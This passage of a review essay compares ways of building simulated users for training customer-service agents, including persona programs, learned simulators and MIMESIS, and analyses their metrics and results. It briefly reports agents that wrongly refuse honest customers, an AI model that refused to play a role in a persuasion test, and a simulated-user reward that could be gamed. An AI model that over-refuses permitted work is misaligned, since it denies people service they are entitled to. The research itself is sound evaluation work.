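All these customers are honest, even the rude ones. Shim and colleagues came across fraud in the marketing research but left it off their list. *AgenticQwen* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes customers who claim something they are not entitled to. In one task, an airline gives gold members cash for a delayed flight and standard members a voucher, and a standard member insists on cash. The agent has to look up the membership and follow the rule. The researchers kept a task only if a stronger model could solve it, which avoids the impossible users who make worst-case training useless.

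After three rounds of reinforcement learning on increasingly difficult tasks, the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate on τ²-Bench rose from 31.6% to 60.3% for the shop and from 14.5% to 40.5% for the airline. The training also added many new branches to the tasks, so it is unknown how much the lying customers contributed. Lyu and colleagues report overall success rather than separate rates for resisting false claims and wrongly refusing honest customers.

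When a record settles the matter, an agent can refuse false claims and pay honest ones by checking the record for every customer. When it can't check a claim, such as one that a parcel arrived damaged, refusing more false claims can mean refusing more honest ones too. For example, suppose a hypothetical agent receives 1,000 such claims, 20 of them false. It pays half of the false claims and refuses 1% of the honest ones, making about 20 mistakes. After training on equal numbers of honest and lying customers, it pays only 10% of the false claims but refuses 4% of the honest ones. Its error rate in training falls from 25.5% to 7%, but its mistakes on the original 1,000 claims rise to about 41, because it refuses eight more false claims and about 29 more honest ones.

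In *TACT-Bench*, Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026) pair each simulated customer who wants something forbidden with at least one who makes a similar but permitted request. An agent gets credit for refusing the first only in proportion to its success with the second, so an agent that refuses everybody scores zero. The two existing defenses they tested reduced failures with the dishonest customers by only 8% to 9% on average and did not reliably improve the combined score. They did not train an agent against these customers. Testing an agent on such pairs before and after training like Lyu and colleagues' would show whether it had learned to check claims or merely to distrust customers.

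## Persona programs evolved to match real customers

In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026) started from recordings of real people, whereas most of the difficult customers described so far came from lists that researchers wrote or from searches for whatever made a particular agent fail. The team had a language model repeatedly rewrite a program that writes personas, and kept the versions whose simulated customers behaved most like the people in the recordings. They then trained an agent with the resulting simulated customers and let people chat with it. They call the method Persona Policies, where "policies" means the instructions for the simulated customer, not the agent's own policy.

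### From one task to ten customers

The program is Python code that contains prompts. For a shop or airline task from τ²-bench, it first has a language model invent all $N$ customers together, so that it can make them differ, and mark which behaviors from a list each one shows. Then a language model writes, separately for each customer, a page of instructions on how to play that person. The program adds these instructions to the benchmark's usual prompt, and the customer's goal and private facts are supposed to stay the same.

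The list initially had four behaviors: terse, skeptical, frustrated and ambiguous. One program from the search replaced them with habits that are much easier to act out. A customer might split a thought over several short messages, give at most one detail at a time, type in lowercase with typos, answer only the last thing the agent mentioned, or show stress when the agent is slow.

In one task, a customer named Yusuf wants to exchange a fleece jacket for a red one with a half zipper and to change his address. The program generated ten personas for him, including an anxious commuter on the subway, a legal clerk with two monitors, a retired teacher squinting at a tablet, and a parent cooking dinner next to a screaming toddler.

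These ten are less varied than they look. The program marked five of them as reluctant to give information and five as forthcoming, but all ten are instructed to hold something back. The clerk, who is supposed to be efficient and complete, has to withhold his email address. The teacher even has to mistype his, which comes close to breaking the promise that the facts stay the same. A population like this may correct for overly helpful customers by making all of them too unhelpful.

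### Nineteen numbers per conversation

Chopra and colleagues compare simulated customers with real ones by reducing each conversation to a behavioral fingerprint, a list of 19 numbers computed from the customer's messages alone. The numbers are counts and rates, such as words per message, the share of order numbers given in the first message, and how often the customer objects, and they fall under the four dimensions of the User-Sim Index. The real customers are the participants in the τ-bench study behind that index.

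The first part of a program's score is human-likeness. Chopra and colleagues trained a classifier made of 200 decision trees to tell the fingerprints of real customers from those of the default simulated customer. If $E$ is the set of conversations that a program's customers have held, and $\mathbf f_e$ is the fingerprint of conversation $e$, then

$$\text{human-likeness} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E} P(\text{human} \mid \mathbf f_e)$$

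On new tasks, the classifier was right 92% to 99% of the time, depending on the domain and the model playing the customer. Most of its accuracy came from message length. In the shop, with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the customer, three features measuring message length and its variation made up two thirds of the total feature importance.

A program could get a perfect score from this classifier and still simulate customers badly. It could write the same convincing customer ten times. It could also write messages that no person would send but that the classifier accepts as human. The classifier was trained only on real people and the default simulated customer, so it may accept anything sufficiently unlike that default.

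### Coverage as a distance

The second part of the score guards against both problems. A fingerprint is a point in a space with 19 dimensions, so the real customers form a cloud of points, $H$, and the simulated customers for one task form another, $F$. The two-sided Chamfer distance adds up two averages:

$$\text{err} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H} \min_{f \in F} \lVert h - f \rVert \;+\; \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F} \min_{h \in H} \lVert f - h \rVert$$

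The first is the average distance from a real customer to the nearest simulated one, and it is large when the population misses people. The second runs the other way and is large when simulated customers resemble nobody. Chopra and colleagues then scale the result by $d_{\text{ref}}$, the average distance between two real customers:

$$\text{coverage} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{err}}{2\,d_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

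Take two dimensions and three real customers at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4). The distances between them are 3, 4 and 5, so $d_{\text{ref}} = 4$. Here are four possible populations:

| Simulated customers | Real to nearest simulated | Simulated to nearest real | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at (3, 4) | 4 | 3 | 0.125 |
| All at (0, 0) | 2.33 | 0 | 0.708 |
| One each at (1, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 3) | 1 | 1 | 0.750 |
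| Copies of all three real customers, plus one at (0, 16) | 0 | 3 | 0.625 |

The last population would get a perfect score on the first average alone, despite its absurd fourth member, and the population that copies a single customer would get one on the second average alone. Even when both averages are used, the population that copies a single customer scores 0.708, almost as much as the one that comes close to every customer, so a fairly high coverage score does not prove that a population is varied.

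The formula also ignores proportions. Suppose nine in ten real customers are terse and one in ten is chatty. A simulated population with one terse and nine chatty customers, each a perfect copy of a real one, has an error of zero. In the earlier bound on real failures, $C$ would be 9, because terse customers are nine times as common in reality as in training. Persona Policies therefore matches the range of behavior in the recordings more than how often each behavior occurs.

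### The search and its archive

A program's total score is a weighted average of human-likeness and coverage. Each round of the search has four steps:

1. The current program writes customers for five practice tasks, and they talk to a fixed agent.
2. The fingerprints of these conversations give the program its score.
3. A language model reads some of the most and least human-like conversations and writes a short critique.
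4. A language model rewrites the program with the critique in view. It can change the prompts, the code or the list of behaviors.

Over a search of at most 70 rounds, the number of customers per task rises from 5 to 8 and then to 10, and the weight on coverage rises with it.

If the search always continued from the program with the highest total score, it could easily get stuck. Suppose one program scores 0.8 for human-likeness and 0.2 for coverage, and another scores 0.3 and 0.6. With equal weights, the first wins by 0.50 to 0.45, and the search discards the second along with its more varied list of behaviors. Chopra and colleagues avoid this with an archive method called MAP-Elites, which sorts programs into a grid by their two scores and keeps the best one in each cell. Both programs survive because they fall in different cells, and a later rewrite can start from the second and make its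 customers more convincing. The archive only preserves variety among programs, so variety among the customers has to come from the coverage score.

### How close the customers came

These are the results on 40 shop tasks that the search had not used, with Qwen3-Next-80B playing the customer:

| Customers | Human-likeness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Default simulated customer | 0.107 | 0.046 |
| Ten personas from a single prompt | 0.291 | 0.100 |
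| Persona program before the search | 0.356 | 0.017 |
| Persona program after the search | 0.784 | 0.602 |
| Real people | 0.953 | 0.614 |

Asking a language model for ten different customers hardly helped, and the two-stage program also hardly helped until the search rewrote it. Coverage rose by similar amounts, to 0.608 and 0.548, when two other models played the customer. Chopra and colleagues attribute the improvement to replacing adjectives with rules. An instruction to answer one question at a time changes the conversation directly, while "skeptical" leaves open what the customer would type.

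The near tie with real people, 0.602 against 0.614, is partly due to group size. Each task has ten simulated customers but only three real ones, and a larger group is more likely to have a member close to any given person. Ten real people would probably score well above 0.614. The default customer is also at a disadvantage because it held only one conversation per task. The single-prompt row is the fair comparison because it also has ten customers.

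A separate check compares how often different values occur, one feature at a time. The evolved customers' distributions overlapped with people's by 79% on average, compared with 56% for the default customer. The evolved customers wrote 11.4 words per message, people wrote 9.2 and the default customer wrote 54.6. The overlap was only 53% for the length of the first message, where the evolved customers had become too brief, writing 13 words to people's 20.

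Chopra and colleagues also repeated the search with sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a message's meaning, instead of the 19 counts. Human-likeness rose from 0.01 to 0.70, so the method doesn't depend on their choice of features. But coverage rose only from 0.46 to 0.56, and they had to drop the second half of the distance to get a usable score, because none of the simulated customers overlapped with the real ones in this space. The evolved customers type like people, but the content of their messages is still easy to distinguish from that of real messages.

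Another run started from a list of purely cooperative behaviors (polite, forthcoming, trusting and patient) and ended with slightly higher scores than the original. The researchers conclude that the search found the reluctant behavior in the data. The critique step also contributed, since its prompt lists overly cooperative users without typos or pushback as a weakness to look for.

### Human or bot?

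Twenty people recruited online read shop conversations and marked each customer as "human", "bot" or "not sure". Four failed to finish or missed an obvious bot the researchers planted, which left 16 raters and 87 conversations. The remaining raters judged the evolved customers to be human 80.4% of the time, close to the rate for real customers, and the default customer 46.5% of the time.

The difference is too large to be chance. But the raters were much easier to fool than the classifier, which correctly identified 98.8% of conversations when the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, played the default customer. The raters also judged one conversation at a time, so they could not have noticed if the customers all resembled one another. The ratings are evidence of realism only, so the customers' value for training needs a separate test, as with Shi and colleagues' restaurant simulators.

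### Training on the evolved customers

For that test, Chopra and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the same agent, Gemma-4-31B, with the same settings and the same number of training steps. One learned from conversations with the default customer. The other learned from a mixture of those and conversations with the evolved customers. They tested both with the default customer and with the skeptical, incoherent, impatient and confused customers of τ-Trait, which neither had met in training. The table gives the number of shop tasks completed, out of 40:

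| Customer | No fine-tuning | Default customer only | Default and evolved customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 26 | 27 | 30 |
| Skeptical | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Incoherent | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Impatient | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Confused | 8 | 11 | 16 |

Across the four difficult customer types, the agent succeeded in 40 of 160 conversations, up from 34, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 17%. Five of the six extra successes came from confused customers, who keep doubting what they said earlier. Chopra and colleagues note that this habit is common among the evolved customers and rare in the default one, so the agent had probably learned to deal with it. Training with the evolved customers made no difference with impatient and incoherent customers.

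The airline results are less clear because the paper's figures are inconsistent. The agent trained on the mixture had an average success rate of 41.3% with difficult customers. The paper reports an average of 40.0% for the other agent, but the four rates it lists for that agent average 33.8%, so the gain is either about 1 point or about 7.5 points. When the researchers trained agents on both domains together, the agent trained on the mixture succeeded in six more conversations out of 240.

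The earlier tests used only simulated customers. In the live study, 36 people recruited online played customers of the shop and the airline. They talked to both agents in random order without knowing which was which, and completed 239 chats, 116 with the agent trained on the default customer and 123 with the one trained on the mixture. The success rate was 29.5% for the default-trained agent and 36.4% for the mixture-trained agent, a relative gain of 23%. Unwanted actions fell from 18.6% to 10.2%.

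### How certain the live result is

Chopra and colleagues report no confidence intervals, but a rough one is easy to work out. If the chats were independent, the standard error of the difference in success would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.295 \times 0.705}{116} + \frac{0.364 \times 0.636}{123}} \approx 0.061$$

The 6.9-point gain then has a 95% interval from about −5 to +19 points. The 8.4-point drop in unwanted actions has an interval from about −17 to +0.5 points. Neither result rules out that the two agents are equally good, although the second comes close. The intervals are also approximate because each person contributed several chats and the reported percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of chats out of 116 and 123. The researchers may have left some chats out or averaged in another way.

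They also compare the agents within each task, which gives an odds ratio of 2.06. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Calculated from the overall percentages, the ratio is much smaller:

$$\frac{0.364 / 0.636}{0.295 / 0.705} \approx 1.4$$

The two figures can both be right. Take an invented study in which 30% of the chats are on easy tasks and 70% on hard ones:

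| Tasks | Agent A succeeds | Agent B succeeds | Gain in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 89% | 9 | 2.0 |
| Hard | 8% | 15% | 7 | 2.0 |
| All | 29.6% | 37.2% | 7.6 | 1.4 |

A gain of a few points can double the odds when the success rate is near 0% or 100%, but doubling them in the middle of the scale takes a much larger gain, such as from 30% to 46%. Pooling the tasks moves both agents' success rates towards the middle, where a difference of 7.6 points changes the odds less. The agent's performance is the same in both calculations, and reading 2.06 as "twice as likely to succeed" overestimates the benefit.

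According to *Rothman diagrams* (2025), an analysis of such measures in epidemiology, this effect is small unless the groups differ strongly in risk and the odds ratio is far from 1. If this effect accounts for most of the gap, some tasks in the live study were probably very easy and others nearly impossible. But an earlier paper, also called *Rothman diagrams* (2023), points out that a change after splitting the data can have other causes. One agent may have been given slightly harder tasks, or the training may have helped more on some tasks than on others.

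Comparing within tasks removes the noise from differences in difficulty. If the tasks were like those in the invented study, the 95% interval around 2.06 would run from roughly 1.0 to 4.4. A real improvement is therefore more likely than it appears from the raw percentages, but not firmly established.

### What the participants' cards may have done

Unlike ordinary customers, the participants also saw two suggestion cards, written by a language model, before each reply. One card suggested a way to move the task forward, such as giving a ZIP code, and the other suggested doubting, withholding or pushing back. The cards included order numbers and similar details only when the agent asked for them. Participants typed their own words, but the cards steered them towards the same reluctance that the evolved customers show. Without the cards, people might have been more forthcoming, and the agent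 trained on reluctant customers might have had less of an advantage.

The researchers had good reason to use cards, because a benchmark task written for a language model contains stage directions and sometimes hints at the solution, so they could not simply hand it to a person. But the cards could have given only the facts and left out the suggestions to resist. Running both versions would show how much the cards mattered.

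Chopra and colleagues attribute the gains to the variety of the evolved customers. But the evolved customers were also more realistic than the default customer, so realism might explain the gains instead. The agent might have learned just as much from a single realistic customer who writes short messages and gives one detail at a time. To separate the two explanations, a third agent could train on the same number of conversations, all with one evolved customer. If it did as well with people as the agent trained on the mixture, realism would be enough to explain the gains. A fourth agent could train on the ten personas from a single prompt, which have different descriptions but behave much alike.

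### Aiming for the widest range

Three months earlier, in *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) had also evolved a program that writes personas, but they used no recordings of people in the search. They wanted populations that include every kind of person who could exist, however rare.

The method starts with a subject, such as village life in rural Japan or job losses caused by AI. A language model writes a questionnaire about it with two or three scales, such as trust in institutions and support for radical change. A persona program generates 25 personas, and a language model answers the questionnaire as each of them. The answers determine each persona's position on the scales. The search rewards programs whose personas fill the whole space of possible positions. Its six measures include the share of randomly chosen positions that have a persona within a set distance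 and the volume enclosed by the outermost personas.

On new questionnaires, with 100 personas each, the best program covered 59% of the space. A prompt asking for diversity covered 52%, but its outermost personas enclosed about half as much volume (0.36 against 0.68), so its coverage missed the extremes. Personas sampled from Nemotron-Personas, a collection built to match US demographic statistics, covered 31%. Matching the real proportions of ages and occupations evidently adds little variety when the same model answers for every persona.

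All the programs that survived the early part of the search used ordinary code to choose positions spread evenly over the scales, and used the language model only to describe a person at each position. Because the code chooses the positions, the model's tendency to give a few typical answers (mode collapse) affects the population less.

The measured variety is partly an artefact of how the personas are written. Many descriptions contain the persona's scores on the same scales the questionnaire measures. One civil servant's description gives his trust in institutions as 0.977, and a model that reads this will naturally tick "strongly agree". Paglieri and colleagues therefore tried two other tasks, telling a joke and arguing after a car crash. The evolved personas were more varied there too, and some of the drivers quarrelled, while personas from other methods stayed polite. But the results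 were noisier, and higher questionnaire scores were no longer clearly associated with more varied behavior.

### Frequencies or extremes

Paglieri and colleagues argue that covering the full range is the more flexible aim, since a developer can always sample from a wide population later to match any real one. This is true in principle, but reweighting can make averages over the population noisy. Suppose 100 personas are spread evenly and 90% of real customers fall in a region that contains only ten of the personas. After reweighting, those ten carry 90% of the weight, and an average over the population is about as noisy as one over 12 equally weighted personas. The developer also needs to know what share of real customers falls in each region, and the personas in the crowded region have to be realistic, which searching for range does not test.

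Matching recordings has a different weakness, which is that the recordings may not include rare kinds of customers. Chopra and colleagues' reference for the shop consisted of 222 conversations. A kind of customer who makes up 1% of the public has an 11% chance of not appearing in a sample of that size, and one who makes up 0.1% has an 80% chance. The second half of the Chamfer distance adds to the problem by penalizing any simulated customer who is far from everyone in the recordings, so a program can get a worse score for producing a realistic customer of a missing kind.

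In the earlier bound, simulating the full range of customers lowers the uncovered share $e$ but tends to raise $C$. Matching the frequencies of real customers keeps $C$ near 1, but $e$ then depends on which customers are in the sample. A shop that has thousands of transcripts and wants to raise its average success rate should match the frequencies in them, because rare customers have little effect on that average and practice with improbable ones takes time from the rest.

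The case for simulating extreme users is strongest when one failure can do serious harm. Paglieri and colleagues give the example of a mental health chatbot that meets a distrustful user with severe symptoms. Suppose one user in 1,000 is like this, and failing them is 500 times as bad as failing anyone else. If the developer weights each kind of user by how common they are and how much harm failing them does, these users should get about a third of the total weight. Matching real frequencies would give them 0.1%, and spreading simulated users evenly over personality scales would give them whatever share of the personality space they occupy.

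Before launch, a developer has no customer transcripts to match, so they have little choice but to start with a wide range of personas. Once customers arrive, their conversations can show how common each persona should be, as long as the developer keeps some of the rare personas that don't appear in the first few hundred conversations.

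## Persona prompts compared with simulators trained on human conversations

Developers can use transcripts to decide how common each persona should be. They can also use them to train a simulator that needs no persona. Suh and colleagues tested whether persona prompts or trained simulators produce a better assistant. They trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users and kept everything else the same.

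### Four simulated users

The simulated users all ran on the same model, Qwen2.5-14B, and pursued goals taken from WildChat, the collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They differed in where the user's messages came from:

- In plain role-play, the model writes every message. Its instructions ask it to be vague at first, make little effort and sometimes make mistakes.
- With a real opening, the first message comes from a WildChat user, and the model writes the rest under the same instructions.
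- With random personas, the conversation also has a real opening, but the instructions change from one conversation to the next. The pool contains the original instructions and three difficult personas, which cover the four behaviors on Shim and colleagues' list.
- The learned simulator also starts from a real opening. Suh and colleagues had fine-tuned it on the users' side of 268,636 English conversations, including the point at which each user stopped.

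Three of the four use real openings, so differences between the assistants they train come from how the user behaves after the first message.

### Rewards from judges

The assistant, a small model called Qwen2.5-3B, held conversations of up to five exchanges without being told the user's goal. Two other language models then read each conversation together with the goal, and each scored it from 0 to 10 on how well the answers served the goal and how useful and clear they were. The reward was the average of the two scores.

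A score of 7 means little by itself, because some requests are much easier than others. The reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), therefore compares conversations that start from the same request. The assistant holds five of them, and a conversation with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of the five rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation. Rewards of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 give advantages of about −1.4, −0.7, 0, 0.7 and 1.4. Training makes the assistant's messages more likely if they come from conversations with a positive advantage, and less likely if the advantage is negative.

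This works only if the five users are equally demanding. If a group mixed impatient users with easygoing ones, training would penalise good messages just because they went to impatient users. Suh and colleagues therefore gave all five users in a group the same persona. Each training run took about 100,000 simulated conversations.

### Results on WildBench

They first tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from WildChat users. The assistant reads a real conversation and writes the next reply. Three judge models not used in training then check the reply against a list of about 11 requirements written for that conversation. The assistant that meets more requirements wins the comparison, and a tie counts as half a win.

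| Simulated user in training | Wins against the initial assistant | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial assistant) | – | 51.1% |
| Plain role-play | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Real opening | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Real opening and random personas | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Learned simulator | 68.4% | 61.5% |

The assistant trained with personas won 51.0% of its comparisons with the one trained on real openings alone. The margin of error was 2.8 points, so the added variety made no detectable difference here. In a repeat with an even smaller assistant, the figure was 52.2%, with the same margin of error. The assistant trained with the learned simulator beat the persona-trained one 58.5% of the time.

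Three difficult personas are a weak test of variety, though. The original instructions already asked for vagueness and mistakes, and Suh and colleagues did not check whether the personas changed behavior much. A larger pool, or personas evolved to match real customers, might have done better. The margins of error account only for the choice of test conversations. Each combination of assistant and simulator had only one training run, so a difference of a point or two could come from luck in training.

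Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without a simulated user. It wrote single replies to real WildChat conversations, and the same judges scored each reply. On WildBench, it beat the persona-trained assistant 57.9% of the time and about tied with the assistant trained with the learned simulator. WildBench suits this method because it also tests single replies to fixed conversations. Still, a developer who has transcripts can evidently end up with a worse assistant by adding a role-played user than by training on the transcripts directly.

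### Tests with other simulators

A single reply can't show whether an assistant copes with a whole conversation. Suh and colleagues therefore paired each assistant with every simulator, including the second learned simulator that they had kept out of training. Its data came from later WildChat conversations, mostly with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini. The table gives average judge scores out of 100, with one column for each assistant:

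| Tested with | Initial | Plain role-play | Real opening | Personas | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Learned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Learned, later data | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with plain role-play scored 88.5 with its own simulator but 73.0 with the learned simulator, which it had not trained with. The assistant trained with the learned simulator scored highest with every simulator tested, including those the other assistants had trained with. By contrast, learned simulators produced the less robust policies in Shi and colleagues' restaurant experiment. Suh and colleagues had about 200 times as many conversations and a much stronger model, which probably explains much of the difference.

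Personas look more useful here than on WildBench. They raised the score by 2.1 points with both learned simulators, well above the margin of about 0.3. This closed half of the gap between the real-opening assistant and the learned simulator's assistant in one row and a quarter in the other. A few difficult personas may help an assistant manage a conversation without improving the single replies that WildBench measures.

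The gap between the assistants also grew during a conversation when the learned simulator played the user. Scores fell in later turns, and fell faster for the assistant trained on real openings and role-play than for the one trained on the learned simulator. With a role-played user, scores stayed about level. Role-played users send orderly follow-ups and almost never end the conversation themselves, so an assistant trained only with them learns little about difficult later turns.

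### Larger simulators

To test whether a more capable model would play users better, Suh and colleagues replaced the model behind the personas with the newer Qwen3, in two sizes. Neither size trained a significantly better assistant than the original model did. The researchers conclude that larger role-played simulators bring no gain. This is slightly too strong, because the assistant trained with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 beat the one trained with the 14-billion-parameter version in 53.3% of comparisons, with a margin of 2.7 points.

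The benefit was clearer for learned simulators. The assistant trained with a 32-billion-parameter simulator won 56.8% of its comparisons against the assistant trained with a 14-billion-parameter simulator, and 75.0% against the initial assistant. But going from 7 to 14 billion parameters made no significant difference.

Developers would like to predict such gains without training an assistant each time. One possible predictor is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real users' messages. But its biggest drop, from 4.85 to 4.22, came between the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions, a step that didn't improve the assistant. The largest version lowered it only to 4.01. Across all the simulators, realistic message length, meaning and stopping points were roughly associated with better assistants, while realistic word length and capitalization were not. A developer who checks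 only whether simulated users type like people may therefore be measuring something that doesn't matter for training.

### The study with people

The 283 participants each wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. They worked for at least five turns, and at each turn they saw replies from two assistants side by side, chose one and continued from it.

The assistant trained with the learned simulator won 58.1% of its comparisons with the initial assistant (95% interval 54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% against the assistant trained on plain role-play. The role-play assistant won only 50.6% against the initial assistant, although it had scored higher on WildBench and with every simulator. Higher scores on WildBench or with simulators therefore don't guarantee that people will notice an improvement.

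Suh and colleagues did not test the persona-trained assistant or the one trained with real openings and ordinary role-play with people. Their human study therefore compares an assistant trained with plain role-play to one trained with a simulator that had both real openings and learned replies. On WildBench, adding only real openings to role-play gave a 55.2% win rate against plain role-play, so the openings may account for part of the 57.3%.

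Writing tasks probably also favoured the learned simulator. On WildBench, the assistant trained with it met 12.9 percentage points more requirements than the plain role-play assistant in creative writing, but the two did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding. The 58% result could therefore greatly overstate its advantage for people who need help with code. Participants also continued from whichever reply they preferred, so each assistant often had to build on the other's work, and an assistant whose early questions led to better replies three turns later would get only part of the credit.

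### A much smaller difference in a second experiment

Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, ran a similar comparison with a smaller simulator, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Their assistant was Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same model that Suh and colleagues had used for their repeat. These are the shares of WildBench requirements it met:

| Simulated user | Source of the reward | Requirements met |
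|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 28.8% |
| Role-played | Separate judge | 39.8% |
| Role-played | Simulated user | 40.5% |
| Learned | Separate judge | 40.6% |
| Learned, with private evaluations | Separate judge | 41.1% |
| Learned, with private evaluations | Simulated user | 41.4% |

With a separate judge, the ordinary learned simulator led role-play by only 0.8 points when both simulated users started from real opening messages. In the closest comparison by Suh and colleagues, which used the same assistant, the gap was 5.1 points. Naous and colleagues used a smaller simulator, which could explain the difference, since the largest learned simulator had been the most useful. But they also rewarded every turn instead of the whole conversation and used different judges, so the cause is uncertain. Each score averages three rounds of answers from one trained assistant, with standard deviations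 of 0.2 to 1.0 points, so most of the differences in the table are too small to interpret.

The private evaluations are their main addition. Before writing each message, the simulated user notes what it thinks of the last answer and rates it from 1 to 5. People often don't express such judgments. In WildChat, a language model classified 84.6% of users' reactions as neutral, 14.2% as criticism and 1.3% as praise. The simulator's ratings agreed moderately with real users' ratings in another set of conversations (rank correlation 0.38, compared with 0.24 for the role-played version).

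When these ratings replace the judge, training needs less than half as much computing, but the result depends entirely on one model. If the simulated user is too easily satisfied, it will stop asking for improvements and also reward the assistant for not making them, a problem that a separate judge might catch.

### *MIMESIS* and the difficulty of real users

Simulated users can sound realistic and still make the task too easy. *MIMESIS* tested one GPT-5.5 agent on τ-bench with real and simulated users. The agent's success rate was 63.6% with real users, but 82.4% to 84.4% when GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user. Two small general models, Qwen3.5-4B and 9B, made the task too hard, and the success rate fell to about 48%. With every simulator trained to imitate users, the agent's success rate was within 10.3 percentage points of its rate with real users.

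The 63.6% equals the success rate with people in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, where the agent ran on GPT-5.2. If it comes from the same conversations, part of the 20-point gap is due to a better agent, not easier users.

Users who are too easy also waste training, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every conversation gets the same reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, every task is equally hard, and each group has eight conversations, the number used in the *MIMESIS* training runs. All eight conversations then succeed in 23% of groups at a success rate of 83%, but in only 3% at 63.6%.

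The *MIMESIS* simulator is a single model that went through three stages of training:

1. It learned to predict the user's next message from 21 million examples of human conversation.
2. It learned to write a private thought before each message, using 2,155 conversations in which people had reported why they wrote each message and how they felt about the answers.
3. It practised 24 simulation tasks with reinforcement learning. In one of them, it played customers who showed one of 13 difficult behaviors or, in a third of cases, none.

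A language model had found those behaviors in the 2,155 conversations. The most common was judging an answer by a standard the user had never mentioned. Others included refusing to answer the assistant's questions and contradicting an earlier statement. Someone writing a list of difficult customers is unlikely to put unspoken standards first, because they are hardly visible in a transcript.

The reward for these behaviors combines four scores between 0 and 1:

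$$r = \frac{2.0\,e + 1.5\,p + 1.0\,n + 0.5\,c}{5}$$

Here $e$ stands for showing the behavior, $p$ for showing it at a suitable point, $n$ for sounding natural and $c$ for keeping to the facts of the task. The reward is halved if the simulator announces the behavior instead of acting it out ("as a frustrated customer, I will now..."). The larger of the two simulators did this in 41% of its first practice conversations but had almost stopped within 50 training steps. Keeping to the facts counts for only a tenth of the reward, so a simulator that gets them wrong can still score 0.9.

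### Agents trained with *MIMESIS*

The researchers then froze the simulator and trained an agent, Qwen3-8B, with it. They trained a second copy of the agent with GPT-5.5 as the user. They tested both in eight environments with nine simulated users that neither had encountered in training. The agent averaged about 18.5 before training, 26.10 after training with GPT-5.5, and 29.54 after training with *MIMESIS*. Training with GPT-5.5 therefore produced more than two thirds of the gain that training with *MIMESIS* did.

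The lead held with every test user, ranging from 1.5 to 4.6 points. It was 4.3 points with GPT-5.6, a close relative of the simulator that had trained the losing agent. But the lead was very uneven across tasks. Averaging over the test users gives these scores for the five environments used in training:

| Environment | Before training | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with the learned simulator |
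|---|---|---|---|
| FunctionGym | 1.0 | 6.3 | 20.5 |
| PersuadeGym | 44.0 | 34.6 | 43.7 |
| TauGym (customer service) | 2.4 | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| TravelGym | 6.4 | 13.3 | 13.8 |
| TurtleGym | 18.2 | 26.8 | 26.8 |

The PersuadeGym row excludes Claude Opus 5 because it refused to play the person being persuaded, which gave every agent a score of zero. In that environment, training with GPT-5.5 made the agent worse at persuading other users, while training with the learned simulator left its performance about the same. In customer service, the setting closest to τ-bench, the learned simulator's advantage was only 1.4 points.

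No people took part in these tests, so it is unknown whether the agent would do better with real users. It is also unclear how much the 13 behaviors contributed. Adding them made the simulator resemble people more closely on three benchmarks, but the researchers did not train an agent with a version without them. GPT-5.5 also differs from the learned simulator in realism, difficulty and variety at once.

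The larger *MIMESIS* simulator can still exaggerate. In one τ-bench task, the customer is a private person who wants a cheaper desk lamp. The human participant asked why the agent needed a name and ZIP code, then gave both. The simulator kept refusing to identify itself and finally asked for a transfer. An agent can't learn how to reassure cautious customers if the simulated customer never gives in.

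### How one model plays many users

A learned simulator has no list of personas. In the experiment by Suh and colleagues, its variety came partly from giving each conversation a different goal and a different person's opening message. A curt message full of typos would probably lead the model to continue in the same style. The model also sampled its words partly at random, so the same opening could lead to different conversations.

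A simulator trained on a service's logs gives each type of user roughly the weight it has in those logs, without anyone having to define the types. $C$ in the earlier bound on real failures should therefore be close to 1 for that service's own users. However, each conversation counts equally, so someone who used the service 200 times has 200 times the influence of someone who used it once.

The sampling settings also remove some of the variety the model has learned. Suh and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely words more likely, and then allowed only the most likely words that together make up 90% of the probability. If nine in ten users would continue a message with one word and one in ten with another, the temperature lowers the rarer word's probability from 10% to about 4%, and the cutoff then removes it. These settings keep the messages coherent, but they make unusual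 users rarer in training than in the logs.

A service's logs contain only the people who used it, and researchers often remove some of them. Suh and colleagues used only English conversations, from a version of WildChat that excluded those automatic filters had flagged as toxic. They also dropped conversations whose openings many people had copied and pasted, which removed over a third of the English ones. These steps are sensible for building a general assistant, but they also remove many abusive users, whom a customer-service agent will meet. For such users the share $e$ in the bound stays high however large the log is, and written personas may be the only way to include them.

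WildBench doesn't reveal this problem, because its requests also come from WildChat. The second learned simulator was trained on later conversations from the same collection, so testing against it covers other years and other assistants, but not people who would never have used the service. The study with recruited participants is a more independent test.

### Look-ahead bias

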